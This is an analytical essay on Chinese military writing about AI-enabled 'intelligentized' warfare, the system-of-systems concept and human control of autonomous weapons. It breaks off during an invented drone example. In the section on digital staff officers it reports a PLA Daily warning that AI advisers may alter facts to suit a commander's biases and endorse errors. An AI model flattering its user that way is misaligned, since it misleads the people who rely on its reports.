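# Human-machine integration and the "system of systems" in Chinese military doctrine

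## What is intelligentized warfare, and whose writings describe it?

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争, *zhinenghua zhanzheng*) is the Chinese term for war in which armed forces use artificial intelligence and autonomous machines throughout, from reconnaissance and command to strikes and supply. Many of the writers on it serve in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or teach in its academies, and they tend to describe such a war as a contest between whole networks of sensors, weapons and command posts. Critics argue that this view puts the network's performance ahead of human supervision and safety testing. The accuracy of that criticism depends a good deal on which Chinese texts one reads and what kind of texts they are.

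The PLA is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party and answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Bickers, in the American journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, says Xi leads the commission through a "chairman responsibility system", in which even day-to-day defence matters go up to him. Officers start writing about a phrase when Xi adopts it.

### Three stages of modernization

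Chinese planners divide the PLA's modernization into three stages. In mechanized warfare, machines replaced human muscle, and what mattered was the range of tanks, ships and aircraft and the destructive power of their ammunition. From the 1990s, informatized warfare shifted the emphasis to the networks that connect those platforms, and to collecting information while keeping it from the enemy. Intelligentized warfare adds AI and autonomy. This summary follows Pollpeter and Kerrigan's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), which surveyed 52 articles published between October 2017 and December 2020 by Chinese outlets tied to the Party, the government or the PLA. In their reading, information systems help people do tasks in informatized war, whereas AI takes over tasks that people used to do in intelligentized war, which raises the question of human control.

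The older boundary also rests on a theory. In the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's highest research institute, named matter, energy and information as the constituents of war. *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (飯田, 2020), a Japanese study of how the PLA sees military AI, explains that in this theory, one side wins a mechanized war by using matter and energy to destroy the other's people and equipment.

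In June 2019, a contributor to the PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, argued that one form of war gives way to the next when three things change in turn: the technology of the main weapons, the organization of forces, and the way those forces operate. The contributor considered the change in weapons decisive, with the other two following from it. The contributor judged that war was moving into an advanced phase of informatized warfare with increasingly clear intelligent features, so by these criteria a new form of war had not yet arrived.

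A month later the term entered an official document. China's State Council Information Office wrote in its defence white paper, *China’s National Defense in the New Era* (2019), that war was evolving towards informatized warfare and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The official English version uses "intelligent" for the Chinese word 智能化, which the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”* translates as "intelligentized". Foreign observers generally treat this as the first official use, including the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai and Takagi, a Japanese colonel, in *New Tech, New Concepts*, an essay on Chinese plans for AI. Xi had told the Party Congress in October 2017 that the PLA would accelerate "military intelligentization", but that broader expression covers any military use of AI, and he did not speak of a new kind of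 war.

The white paper also acknowledged that the PLA had not finished mechanizing, urgently needed to improve its informatization, and still lagged "far behind the world's leading militaries". The government aimed to largely achieve mechanization by 2020, basically complete modernization by 2035, and build a world-class military by the middle of the century. In November 2020 the defence ministry announced that the PLA had "basically achieved mechanization". A Party plenum that year made the combined development of all three stages the guideline for building the armed forces, and Toyo Keizai reports that this guideline still stands. The stages therefore overlap in practice, so a brigade might receive new vehicles, better data links and its first autonomous drones in the same year.

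### A term without an official definition

No Chinese law or white paper defines intelligentized warfare, according to Toyo Keizai. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that most of the writers they surveyed do not define it either, and they found no consensus on a definition in the PLA research community.

Analysts commonly cite a definition of intelligentized warfare by Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University. He describes it as integrated warfare that rests on Internet of Things systems (networks of connected devices) and uses intelligent weapons with methods of fighting to match. In his definition, it takes place on land, at sea, in the air, in space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains (the cognitive domain is what people on the other side perceive and believe). Masaaki Yatsuzuka of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) traces the definition to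 an article Li published in the PLA Daily on 6 November 2018. *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* (Wang and Dotson, 2019) describes Li as a senior colonel and deputy director of the university's centre for war and crisis response.

Li's definition lists the components of intelligentized warfare and where it is fought, but does not specify who decides to fire. It could describe a force in which a person approves every shot or one in which nobody does. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found another definition in the newspaper *China Defense News*, in which the military uses AI to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence". Li's definition leads readers to look for networks, while the *China Defense News* definition directs their attention to the jobs that machines have taken from people. The latter is more useful for questions about supervision, though fewer analysts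 quote it.

### In, on and out of the loop

In discussions of human control, the "loop" is the cycle in which a person or machine finds a target, decides what to do and acts. The metaphor comes from engineering.

A person is *in the loop* if the machine acts only after that person approves each action. For example, software may mark a lorry in a drone's video as a rocket launcher, but the missile isn't fired until an operator has looked at the picture and pressed the button. A person is *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself while someone watches and can intervene, as when a ship's gun fires on incoming missiles without waiting for an order but an officer at the console can shut it off. *Out of the loop* means that nobody approves the action or is watching in time to stop it, as when a small drone loses its radio link to jamming and dives on the first radar that matches a stored pattern.

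An officer on the loop can supervise a weapon only if there is enough time to react. If the gun takes two seconds to fire and the officer takes five to understand what is happening, the officer is out of the loop, even if formally assigned to supervise.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The ship's gun qualifies while it is firing on its own, even though it has a supervisor, and so does the radar-hunting drone. A drone that navigates alone to a patrol area and then waits for permission to strike does not qualify, and neither does a missile that homes on a ship an officer has picked out. The term therefore covers weapons with or without a human supervisor.

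In a PLA Daily article of January 2019, Li argued that the growing abilities of deep neural networks would take people "out of the loop". Pollpeter and Kerrigan quote the passage as one position in an unsettled debate.

### Which texts carry authority

Speeches by Xi and government white papers are the most authoritative sources because they commit the leadership, but they give little detail. The government announced intelligent warfare in half a sentence. The military strategic guideline is more detailed, but according to NIDS, the PLA does not disclose it. It typically covers operational doctrine, unit structure and training. The Central Military Commission adopted a new guideline in 2019. Wuthnow and Fravel (2022), in *China's Military Strategy for a 'New Era'*, recount that the US Department of Defense inferred the change from remarks in which Xi told the PLA to "thoroughly implement"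 it.

The best-known teaching text is the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, which the National Defense University published that August. China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook* describes it as a core textbook for senior officers, with new material on intelligentization. The book matters because future generals have to study it, but nobody can say how much. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute has described its importance inconsistently. The page introducing the institute's translation, *ITOW: 2020 Science of Military Strategy*, calls the book a "capstone document" on current strategy. The institute's *Unmasking the Devil in the Details*, which compares the 2017 and 2020 editions, says the series is "not a bible" and that its influence on PLA leaders is almost impossible to gauge. The second description is safer to rely on. The institute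 produced its English version with an automated translation engine, so an argument that depends on a single English word needs checking against the Chinese.

*China Military Science*, a journal of military theory, ranks somewhere below the textbooks. Its articles contribute to a debate and are not binding. Ranking it above the newspapers is a judgment based on depth, since its contributors have room to develop an argument and write for other specialists.

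Foreign analysts rely most heavily on the theory pages of the PLA Daily, which supplied 69 per cent of Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample. The Party vets the paper and the whole force receives it, which gives its articles an implicit authority, but they do not necessarily state official policy. In March 2021 the editors printed two opposing articles side by side, both of which had passed the censors. One contributor expected unmanned systems to conduct nearly all combat, the other rejected the idea, and the editors told readers that many questions remained open. Press articles can also make claims that go far beyond existing technology. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite a writer on a Chinese social-science website who claimed, based on unnamed media reports, that American forces had used a brain-control weapon in 2007 to make Iraqi insurgents surrender.

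Engineering papers are the weakest evidence of what the PLA intends, though they can be the best evidence of what somebody has built or simulated. Citing the leadership in the introduction does not make a paper better evidence of intent. For example, 孙 (2026), *强军利器的人工智能技术*, an article on military AI in a Chinese automation journal, opens with Xi's remarks on AI and manufacturing, then adds the author's own claim that they apply equally to military affairs.

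### Why "doctrine" is a loose word

In most Western armed forces, doctrine means approved guidance on how to fight, which units train by. The PLA has texts of that kind, but almost none of the writings above are among them. *When Will the PLA Finally Update Its Doctrine?* (The Diplomat, 2017) identified the PLA's operational regulations as the rough equivalent and noted that the latest generation then dated from 1999. In November 2020, the Central Military Commission issued its *Guidelines on Joint Operations (Trial)*, with "trial" marking them as provisional. Finkelstein's *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine* (2021) counts them as the first update of joint doctrine in 20 years. China Military Online's *China's guidelines on joint operations aim for future warfare* (2020) reported that a defence ministry spokesman described them as the "top-level code of conduct" in the combat doctrine system.

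Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded in 2021 that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of the basic attributes of intelligentized warfare, and that it would need one before it could have a doctrine for using AI. Commentators often overlook this. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, treats the 2020 textbook as having written intelligentized warfare into doctrine, but the National Defense University had only put it on the syllabus. Most Chinese writing on the subject would be more accurately labeled "military theory."

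### Writers who speak through foreigners

PLA researchers who worry about accountability for autonomous weapons may summarize Western scholars who share the concern instead of writing that the PLA should worry about it. In *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, Metcalf (2022) gives two reasons for this habit. The PLA regards its thinking about new technology as a state secret, and recommending policy is the Party's prerogative. A report on foreign opinion raises the concern without recommending anything. One of Metcalf's examples is a 2021 article on lethal autonomous weapons by Zhang and Yang of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The PLA funded the research, and the article cited only foreign works. Zhang and Yang still drew their own conclusion that the best weapon system at present combines people with machines.

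Chinese authors also cite foreign precedent for other purposes. Yatsuzuka describes a 2017 PLA Daily commentary that pointed to American and Russian robotics plans to warn that the race was speeding up. Foreign examples can support a call to build faster as well as a call for caution, so a summary of a Western ethicist is not automatically a coded warning. Some authors raise concerns without citing foreign examples. In a 2020 PLA Daily article, Wu and Qiao wrote directly that intelligent weapons spread responsibility among designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors until it becomes very hard to assign.

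All this makes it hard to draw conclusions from what the PLA has not published. Metcalf found no publicly available PLA policy on the ethics of military AI, but this could equally mean that the policy is classified or that the Party leadership has not made up its mind. In a military that publishes its rules, it would suggest that no policy had been written. None of the articles on AI ethics that Metcalf examined discussed the Party's role, which is odd because ethics is a political subject in the PLA. He suggests that the writers may have taken that role for granted.

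Assurances that humans will stay in charge are also hard to interpret. An officer who writes one may be stating a requirement for weapon design, repeating the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide wars, or affirming the Party's command of the army. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found the Marxist and Maoist teaching in several articles. Only a design requirement would require a person at the controls. Metcalf advises comparing several sources before drawing a conclusion, but this helps only as far as the sources are independent, and often they are not. Writers at one institute, the Academy of Military Sciences, produced more than a quarter of the articles in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey.

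## What does "system of systems" mean in Chinese military thought?

Much of the vocabulary of intelligentized warfare is older than the PLA's interest in AI. The central word is *tixi* (体系), which translators render as "system" or "system of systems". Chinese officers were writing about war between rival *tixi* in the late 1990s, and the idea explains much of what they later wanted AI for.

### Two Chinese words for "system"

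Chinese has another word for a system, *xitong* (系统). In *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*, a RAND Corporation study, Engstrom (2018) worked out how it differs from *tixi* by studying more than 30 PLA writings. A *xitong* is a discrete system with specific functions, while a *tixi* is a large, integrated system that joins several types of *xitong* and performs many functions. A coastal radar, for example, is a *xitong*. Connecting it to a command post, missile batteries and the lorries that resupply them creates a *tixi* for air defence.

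In 2008 two Chinese authors published a newspaper article whose title stated that confrontation between *tixi* does not equal confrontation between *xitong*, but PLA usage is less consistent. Almost any system is both a whole with parts and a part of something larger, so the choice of word depends on the writer's point of view. Engstrom's example is a personal computer, which is a *tixi* to someone looking at its motherboard and hard drive but a *xitong* to someone looking at the office network. The PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms uses both words for the reconnaissance and intelligence system, and some earlier texts used *xitong* for everything. Engstrom advises readers to give the choice of word little weight unless an author uses both in the same text, in which case *tixi* usually refers to the higher-level system.

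English uses "system" for both *xitong* (系统) and *tixi* (体系), and for at least two other Chinese words: *peixi* (配系), the layout of units or minefields on the ground, and *tizhi* (体制), an organizational hierarchy such as a chain of command. Translations of terms containing *tixi* also vary. One translator writes "systems confrontation", another writes "system-of-systems confrontation", and the official English text of China's 2015 defence white paper has "system-vs-system operations". "System destruction warfare" (体系破击战) aims to break the enemy's *tixi*, which an attacker might do while leaving most of the weapons intact. The English term is especially easy to misread as a plan to destroy weapon systems.

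### Qian Xuesen's workshop

One Chinese source of this thinking is Qian Xuesen, a founder of the country's missile programme. In his book *Engineering Cybernetics*, he set out to organize the design principles engineers used in practice into a discipline. Zheng's *Qian Xuesen and Engineering Cybernetics* traces his work from there to systems engineering and what he called complex giant systems.

In 1990, Qian, Yu Jingyuan and Dai Ruwei published a paper on "open complex giant systems". A national economy is an example because it has a vast number of parts of different kinds, trades with the outside world, and includes people, who change their behaviour when government policy changes. The paper concluded that reductionism, the study of a whole through its separate parts, does not suit such systems, according to the abstract of the 1993 English version in P2P Foundation's *Methodology for the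 Study of Open Complex Giant System*.

The three proposed "metasynthesis" (综合集成) instead. *Some developments in the studies of Meta-Synthesis system approach* (Gu and Tang, 2003) describes it as a way to pool different experts' knowledge and combine their qualitative judgment with quantitative methods. It later became the "hall for workshop of metasynthetic engineering", a setting in which experts and computers work on one problem together. The experts start with a judgment based on experience, such as that the government can cut a food subsidy if it also raises wages. Analysts build a model of that judgment and run it on the available statistics. The experts review the output, reject what seems wrong and change the assumptions, and the analysts run the model again, until the group has a figure it will defend. According to a Chinese history of the workshop by Wang, Zheng and Liu (2021), Yu's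 institute in the space industry applied the approach to subsidies, prices and wages, but poor understanding and the technology of the time limited its use.

In *社会智能科学的形成和发展* (2011), an article on what he called social intelligence science, Dai described the method as people-led and human-machine combined (以人为主、人机结合). PLA authors use similar phrases about weapons today, but Qian's setting was very different, which is a reason not to treat him as the source of a rule that people stay in charge. His experts advised on policy and could have the model revised as often as they liked, whereas the crew of an air-defence gun may have only a few seconds to act. Urbanomic's *Between the Human and the Machinic*, a chapter on Qian and AI, also cautions against separating his ideas from his larger theory of how to manage society and the state.

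The workshop reached the armed forces. Wang, Zheng and Liu list a group under Hu Xiaofeng at the National Defense University that designed a version for strategic military decisions. *综合集成研讨厅的研究现状及AI时代发展机遇*, an Academy of Military Sciences article on the workshop's prospects in the age of AI, acknowledges that research interest has cooled and looks at AI as a way to revive it for strategic assessment. Both are aids for senior staff, far removed from decisions to fire. Qian's influence on the wider culture is easier to see. China Aerospace Studies Institute's *A Complex Systems Engineering Undertaking* examines the role of systems engineering in how China is run, and Ford, Schurtz and Quam (2025) argue that "complex" may have a technical meaning for a PLA planner that it lacks in ordinary English.

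### The American example

The other source is American, and it drew on earlier Soviet ideas. Soviet theorists in the 1980s expected the combination of precision munitions, wide-area sensors and computerized command to change war fundamentally, and they coined the term "reconnaissance-strike complex" for it. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, said in 1984 that such weapons could raise the destructive power of conventional forces at least tenfold. According to CSBA, a defence research institute in Washington, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment then set out to examine whether the Soviets were right.

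Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff from 1994 to 1996, popularised the phrase "system of systems". The American services had bought their sensors, command networks and precision weapons largely as separate programmes. Owens argued that linking them would let a force see more of the battlefield, and hit more of what it saw, than it could if they stayed separate.

Chinese officers probably learned more from American wars than from American essays. Engstrom singles out the Gulf War of 1991 and the Kosovo War of 1999. Yugoslavia's army survived the Kosovo War relatively intact, but its government still lost because the bombing had paralysed the system that made the army useful. PLA authors concluded that an attacker no longer needed to annihilate the enemy's forces to win.

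How much of the resulting theory is Chinese remains open to argument. In a 2010 PLA Daily interview, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology discussed systems operations, which PLA authors have called "basically identical or similar" to the American idea of network-centric warfare. *Gaining Victory in Systems Warfare* (Cozad, Engstrom and colleagues, 2023), a later RAND study, accepts some likeness but traces the concepts largely to the PLA's own Marxist-Leninist military science. Both accounts can be true, since an officer with Marxist training would still have been studying American air campaigns. The evidence for American influence is more direct. Qian's documented military link is to decision support, and any link between him and the theory of how to defeat an enemy is looser.

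### From joint operations to multi-domain precision warfare

The PLA published a theory of joint operations in 2000 and began experiments with integrated joint operations in 2001. In December 2005, after the first phase of experiments ended, Hu Jintao, then chairman of the Central Military Commission, directed an all-army conference to concentrate on "information systems–based system-of-systems operations". The phrase is clumsy in English but clear in Chinese, which uses *xitong* for the information network and *tixi* for the force it connects.

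By then "systems confrontation" (体系对抗) was already in wide use. The term describes modern war as a clash between two operational systems in space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum as well as on land, at sea and in the air. The matching theory of victory, system destruction warfare, holds that a side wins by paralysing the other side's system. Joint operations are related but separate. Wang Yongnan, a PLA specialist whom Cozad and colleagues quote, explained in 2015 that joint operations concern relations among the services, while systems warfare concerns how individual units fit into a structure built for a particular objective.

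The PLA took longer to turn this into something a headquarters could practise. In "target-centric warfare", one of several concepts from the 2010s, planners first list critical targets, then form small, dispersed groups of elite units to deal with each. Cozad and colleagues, who finished their research in December 2021, judged that the PLA was still at an early stage with such concepts.

Multi-domain precision warfare (多域精确战) is the newest name in the series. The US Department of Defense wrote in its 2022 report on the Chinese military that the PLA began discussing it in 2021 as a "core operational concept". In the department's description, a network of sensors and command posts would use big data and AI to quickly find weak points in the American operational system, and forces from several domains would then hit those points with precision strikes. Target-centric warfare already included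 most of this, and the main addition is the explicit role for AI. The description is an American summary of a Chinese discussion, so it is weaker evidence than a PLA regulation would be. Wuthnow, in briefing slides on PLA concepts, mentions "multi-domain integrated joint ops" as a related idea that the PLA is still developing, but the two labels may not mean the same thing.

### The parts of an operational system

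An operational system (作战体系) is the *tixi* the PLA would put together for a particular campaign. Most of it does not exist in peacetime, although parts of the command organization and the reconnaissance system do. A blockade would need a different operational system from a landing, and a large war might need several at once. Engstrom found that most PLA sources agree that an operational system has roughly five component systems.

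| Component | What it does | Main parts in Engstrom's account |
|---|---|---|
| Command (指挥体系) | Decides and directs | Command organization, command posts, command information system |
| Reconnaissance and intelligence (侦察情报体系) | Finds and follows the enemy | Space, near-space, air, sea and ground reconnaissance, and reconnaissance for information operations |
| Firepower strike (火力打击体系) | Hits targets | Air, space, missile, maritime and land forces |
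| Information confrontation (信息对抗体系) | Attacks the enemy's information and protects its own side's | Information attack, information defence |
| Support (保障体系) | Keeps the other four working | Operational, logistics, equipment and information support |

Some authors count four components because they merge firepower strike and information confrontation into a single "operational force system". Others count seven by splitting firepower strike into strike, assault, and air and missile defence. The functions are nearly the same in each list. TRADOC (2025), a US Army account, names the same five components as Engstrom. Wuthnow's slides do too, but they credit Engstrom and so are not independent confirmation. The best support for the five-component list is that Engstrom could take it from the PLA's 2011 dictionary.

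The system of systems is a template, and the PLA lacked parts of it when Engstrom wrote. For example, PLA authors included early-warning satellites in the reconnaissance system before the PLA had them.

### How one system is meant to defeat another

PLA authors often write "1 + 1 > 2" for a system whose parts strengthen one another and "1 + 1 < 2" for one in which damage to one part weakens the rest. An attacker tries to push the enemy's system from the first condition into the second.

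Suppose the enemy defends an island with two radars, a command post and six missile batteries. The attacker's planners first estimate each target's "degree of influence" on the whole defense and look for bottlenecks. Destroying one battery leaves five, but if all six receive their targets from the command post through one relay station, destroying the relay would weaken the defense more than destroying any single battery.

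The attacker then targets the flow of information. A missile could destroy the relay, or jamming or a cyberattack could silence it. The batteries would still have their missiles and crews, but the crews would no longer know where to aim, a condition that PLA authors call "information isolated". Engstrom places this kind of attack first in a rough order of importance, but notes that the PLA is still debating the order. The system's essential elements, which probably include command, reconnaissance and firepower, come second. Its architecture, the physical network of nodes behind these functions, comes third. Attacking the architecture can take many precise strikes over a wide area.

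An attacker can also target the timing of an operational system. Every such system works through a cycle of reconnaissance, control, attack and evaluation. If the attacker destroys a battery just before its order to fire arrives, the defender has to notice the loss, find another battery and start the cycle again. If this happens often enough, the defender is always responding to a situation that has passed.

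The damage lasts only if the attacker moves faster than the defender recovers. If the defenders need 40 minutes to bring a spare relay into service, an attacker who notices and strikes again two hours after the first attack gives them 80 minutes of working air defence, while one who is ready as soon as the spare comes on gives them almost none. Wang therefore wants attackers to assess results in real time during the fighting, as part of a closed loop with sensing, decision and attack.

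The defender also fights back, and Wuthnow notes in his slides the assumption that one's own system can keep working. The PLA wants self-healing operational systems. For example, if the enemy shoots down too many ground-attack aircraft, a commander would reassign their targets to bombers, surface-to-surface missiles or long-range artillery, provided some are available.

There are good reasons to doubt that the method would work so smoothly. It depends on knowing the enemy's network, and Qian Weichao and Yi Xiaoming, writing in 2015 about China's ground forces, admitted that the key nodes are hard to find and even harder to hit with existing forces. Another PLA author called destroying information systems a cheap way to defeat an enemy, but Cozad and colleagues question this. They find that the literature contains many general recommendations about what to attack but little on how to do it.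 An enemy familiar with this literature can also add backup relays.

### Where AI comes in

Even before the PLA had much AI, its theory included tasks that AI could do, most obviously analyzing an adversary's network. An analyst can diagram six batteries and a relay by hand, but a real adversary has thousands of nodes, and they change whenever a ship moves or a headquarters switches to another satellite. Human analysts can map such a network, but the map may be out of date by the time they finish. Software that combines sensor reports and estimates which links matter most could keep the map current.

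Wang describes a commander who proposes several plans, which computers then simulate and compare to find the best. He lists AI among the supporting technologies. This is fairly close to Qian's workshop, although the time available is much shorter. Cozad and colleagues add that PLA authors recognize that such capabilities are well beyond what the PLA has now.

The same logic supports using AI in the attack itself. Software can match weapons to targets faster than a staff can and can reassign them when some are lost. If both sides are trying to cut each other's links, a drone that can recognize its target without a link is useful, but it is also the hardest kind for a distant operator to stop. CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, drew a related conclusion, proposing AI-enabled "human-machine collaborative battle networks" as an answer to systems confrontation.

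All three uses are valuable because they save time. In a contest between two cycles, each minute saved on a step leaves the enemy a minute less to recover. This applies to drawing the map, choosing a plan and deciding whether to fire.

### Judging the whole network

In a 2008 article on measuring operational systems, cited by Engstrom, Wang Zhenlei and Luo Xueshan argued that if war is a contest between networks, counting good weapons is a poor way to predict who wins. They said an assessment should also cover the information systems, how information flows through them, and the "key factors", their term for the people and organizations involved. On this view, a mediocre drone that reports on time may be more useful than an excellent one that cannot communicate with the missile batteries.

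In a system of systems, weapons and the people who operate them are components, valued for what they add to the rest. An officer who spends 30 seconds checking a target adds 30 seconds to the cycle, but may also stop the battery from wasting a missile on a decoy or killing the passengers on a ferry. Whether a measure of the whole network's performance includes that benefit depends on what the measure's designers chose to count.

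The idea of a *tixi* does not by itself determine how much human supervision there is. Designers can judge a network as a whole whether it requires a person to approve every strike as one of its functions or has nobody approving anything. Both networks would be a *tixi*, but they would differ in how their designers divide the work between people and machines.

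## How do Chinese writers divide the work between people and machines?

Chinese authors use at least four expressions for people and machines working together, but the choice of expression rarely shows who decides what. Passages that assign particular jobs show this more clearly, and they usually give dangerous tasks and work with data to machines and leave judgment to people. In November 2026, three contributors to the PLA Daily went further, proposing that people write rules before a battle and that many small parts of the force then make their own decisions under those rules.

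### Four words for working together

The plainest of the four terms is *jiehe* (结合), "combination", which means only that people and machines both take part. When Dai Ruwei, Qian Xuesen's co-author, used it for their workshop, he put "people-led" in front of it. He needed the qualifier because *jiehe* alone would also cover someone who presses one button a day.

Officers use *xietong* (协同), "coordination", to describe infantry and artillery timing their actions to each other. The word implies separate parties with separate jobs, but the parties don't have to be human. Lu Zhisheng used it in the title of a PLA Daily article of October 2018, which presented human-machine coordination as the typical style of intelligentized operations. *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* (Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng, PLA Daily, 12 November 2026) uses "coordination logic" for the rules by which parts of a force that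 act on their own fit their actions together.

*Ronghe* (融合), "fusion", suggests a closer bond. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* (2025), a Chinese engineering review, applies it to systems in which human intuition and machine computation feed into the same decision. It places fusion halfway between weak AI, which handles particular tasks, and strong AI, which would match general human intelligence. It also treats coordination as one kind of fusion, so the two words overlap. English translation makes them even harder to distinguish. The review's bibliography lists two articles from the same 2022 journal issue, and 人机融合智能 becomes "human-machine fusion intelligence" in one title and "human-machine integration intelligence" in the other.

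The word *ronghe* ("fusion") often has nothing to do with people. In March 2026 a military spokesman announced that part of the year's extra defence spending would go to the "fused development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, as Guo (2026) reported in the *Global Times*. PLA texts also use the word for merging sensor data.

*Gongsheng* (共生), "symbiosis", comes from biology and implies that each party depends on the other. The American computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider wrote about "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960, and the 2025 review cites him. Sheng, Liang and Song use the word for what replaces human control and define it as "deep coupling" of people and machines in cognition, decision and action. But they then list some jobs for machines and others for people, a division that *xietong* would describe just as well.

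Chinese writers don't use the four words consistently enough for them to form a scale from loose to close integration, with less human control at each step. The word "fusion" or "symbiosis" in a translation is therefore poor evidence that a writer wants people to do less.

### The usual division of labour

Sheng, Liang and Song would have machines build the picture of the battlefield, process data and break through dangerous defences, while people concentrate on strategic judgment, risk control and ethical choices. Other authors would also have machines draft options and commanders make the final choice.

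Machines are given some work because a computer can compare thousands of radar tracks without getting tired, and because nobody dies when a drone is lost. The reasons for keeping other work for people are more varied. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a PLA Daily article on artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person across most tasks), Rong and Hu (2025) base the human role on "human nature", which is shaped by culture, history, behaviour and values and which they think AI would find very hard to reproduce in full. Hu Xiaofeng knows this kind of software well, having been chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. The article concludes that not all ethical, political and decision-making questions can be outsourced to AI, which should stay under human control as a tool or partner, but it leaves open which of these questions a commander may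 hand over.

The PLA Daily has assured its readers for years that AI cannot replace commanders. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) calls this a promise the newspaper may no longer be able to keep.

Drafting options is the hardest job to assign to either people or machines. Suppose software considers 500 ways to defend a harbour and shows the commander three. The commander makes the final choice, but only among those three, and nobody has reviewed the 497 that the software rejected. If it rejected the best plan because of a faulty radar report, the commander can't choose that plan, however good their judgment. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), published in PLA Daily the week before Sheng, Liang and Song's article, makes the related argument that technology has made the battlefield more transparent but has not removed uncertainty from command. In its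 account, the uncertainty is now in every link of the chain, where it is harder to see.

Handing work to machines may not lighten the human share, because people are left with the harder cases. In the RAND analysis *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future…*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) find that PLA writers expect future war to place growing demands on human decision-makers. Sheng, Liang and Song likewise write that the more intelligent the system becomes, the more it requires of people in cognition, ethics and emergency response.

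### The commander's intent and the digital staff

A 2026 report by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, finds a more specific model in several PLA Daily articles. In this model, a commander sets the intent and AI carries it out, according to Desmarais's Euronews summary of the report, *‘AI is the key to global power status’*. The software would "effectively act as digital staff officers", assigning tasks and coordinating actions in real time.

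In an ordinary headquarters, a commander might say, "Keep the strait closed until morning." Staff officers then work out which ships go where, when they refuel and who takes over if one breaks down. In a digital headquarters, software does this work and redoes it whenever the situation changes.

In this model, the human commander sets an aim and perhaps some limits, and the software plans how to achieve it, including which ship goes where. The summary "humans plan, AI executes" therefore assigns the planning to the wrong side. The commander's degree of control depends on how much the order spells out. "Keep the strait closed" permits far more than "keep the strait closed, and do not fire on anything that is leaving".

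Two articles published in *China Military Science* in mid-2026 differ on how much decision-making to give to machines, according to the Ukrainian news report *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Internetua, 2026). In the first, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian of the PLA's Army Engineering University wants the PLA to gather huge amounts of combat data and display the situation in real time. Algorithms would produce the best plans, and AI would automate decisions as events unfold. The second, by scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology, is more cautious. It proposes strengthening joint human-machine decision-making, with algorithms that help commanders process information and develop their plans.

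Zhu's wording goes beyond the usual division of labour because it refers to automating decisions, not just helping a commander make them. Little can be concluded from this, because the wording has been translated at least once and "decisions" could mean anything from rerouting a supply lorry to firing a missile. The two articles do show that a leading PLA journal will publish both positions.

A digital staff, like a human one, may defer too much to its commander. Liu, in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reports a PLA Daily warning that AI models may alter facts to suit the user's biases and even endorse blatant errors. A commander convinced that the enemy will land in the north may get a staff estimate that agrees. The National University of Defense Technology has tested a "digital chief of staff" in a simulated landing, and its researchers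 concede that it has no baseline for a commander with no recorded decisions, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*. Tuning advice to a commander's past choices makes such software useful, but it might also reinforce the commander's biases.

### Rules in place of orders

The digital staff still sends instructions from a headquarters, and Sheng, Liang and Song want to do without many of them. They describe traditional command as a tree in which reports pass from the branches to the trunk, a central node decides, and orders travel back down level by level. They consider this too slow for intelligentized warfare.

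In their alternative, people do most of the work of command before the fighting, by designing three kinds of rules. Common rules of engagement define what a unit may attack and under what conditions. Limits of authority set how far it may go before it has to ask permission. Coordination logic divides the work among units, so that five of them don't chase the same target. Under these rules, a vast number of "micro-decision centres" work in parallel, each sensing, judging, deciding and acting for itself. No central node directs the whole, but because every centre follows the same framework, the writers expect well-coordinated behaviour to emerge, which they call "order within disorder".

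They claim two benefits, speed and resilience. The claim about resilience follows from the theory of systems confrontation. In the earlier island example, all six missile batteries depended on one relay station. If each battery had its own sensors and rules, it could keep operating without the relay, and an enemy that had identified the relay as the network's bottleneck would gain less by attacking it.

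The arrangement resembles what Western armies call mission command, in which a superior states the goal and leaves the method to subordinates. But a human subordinate can tell when an order no longer makes sense. If the enemy column that a lieutenant was told to ambush turns out to be refugees, the lieutenant can let it pass. A micro-decision centre that runs on software will let it pass only if its rules account for refugees or the software can recognise that the case lies outside them.

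Sheng, Liang and Song argue that drone swarms are too unpredictable for forces that rely on plans made in advance, but their rules are also made in advance. A rule covers more than a plan, since it can send two drones to any bay where a certain kind of boat appears, while a plan might send them to one particular bay at 02:10. A rule still fails when the enemy arrives in something that was not foreseen when the rule was written.

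All of this is a proposal, and the article does not order anyone to adopt it.

### An invented example: 40 contacts at night

The following unit, including its numbers and rules, is imaginary. It guards a stretch of coast with two radars, a receiver that picks up ships' identification signals, and 40 drones that carry cameras and small warheads. A commander and three officers run it.

In the afternoon they write the rules. The rule of engagement is that a drone may attack a boat within 12 km of the shore if radar and camera both match it to a known type of uncrewed enemy boat and the camera shows nobody aboard. If the camera shows people, the drone must refer the decision to the commander. The limits of authority are one drone per boat and ten attacks in all, after which the commander has to renew permission. Under the coordination logic, the nearest drone with enough battery takes a contact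 and alerts the others, and the next nearest steps in if the first fails.

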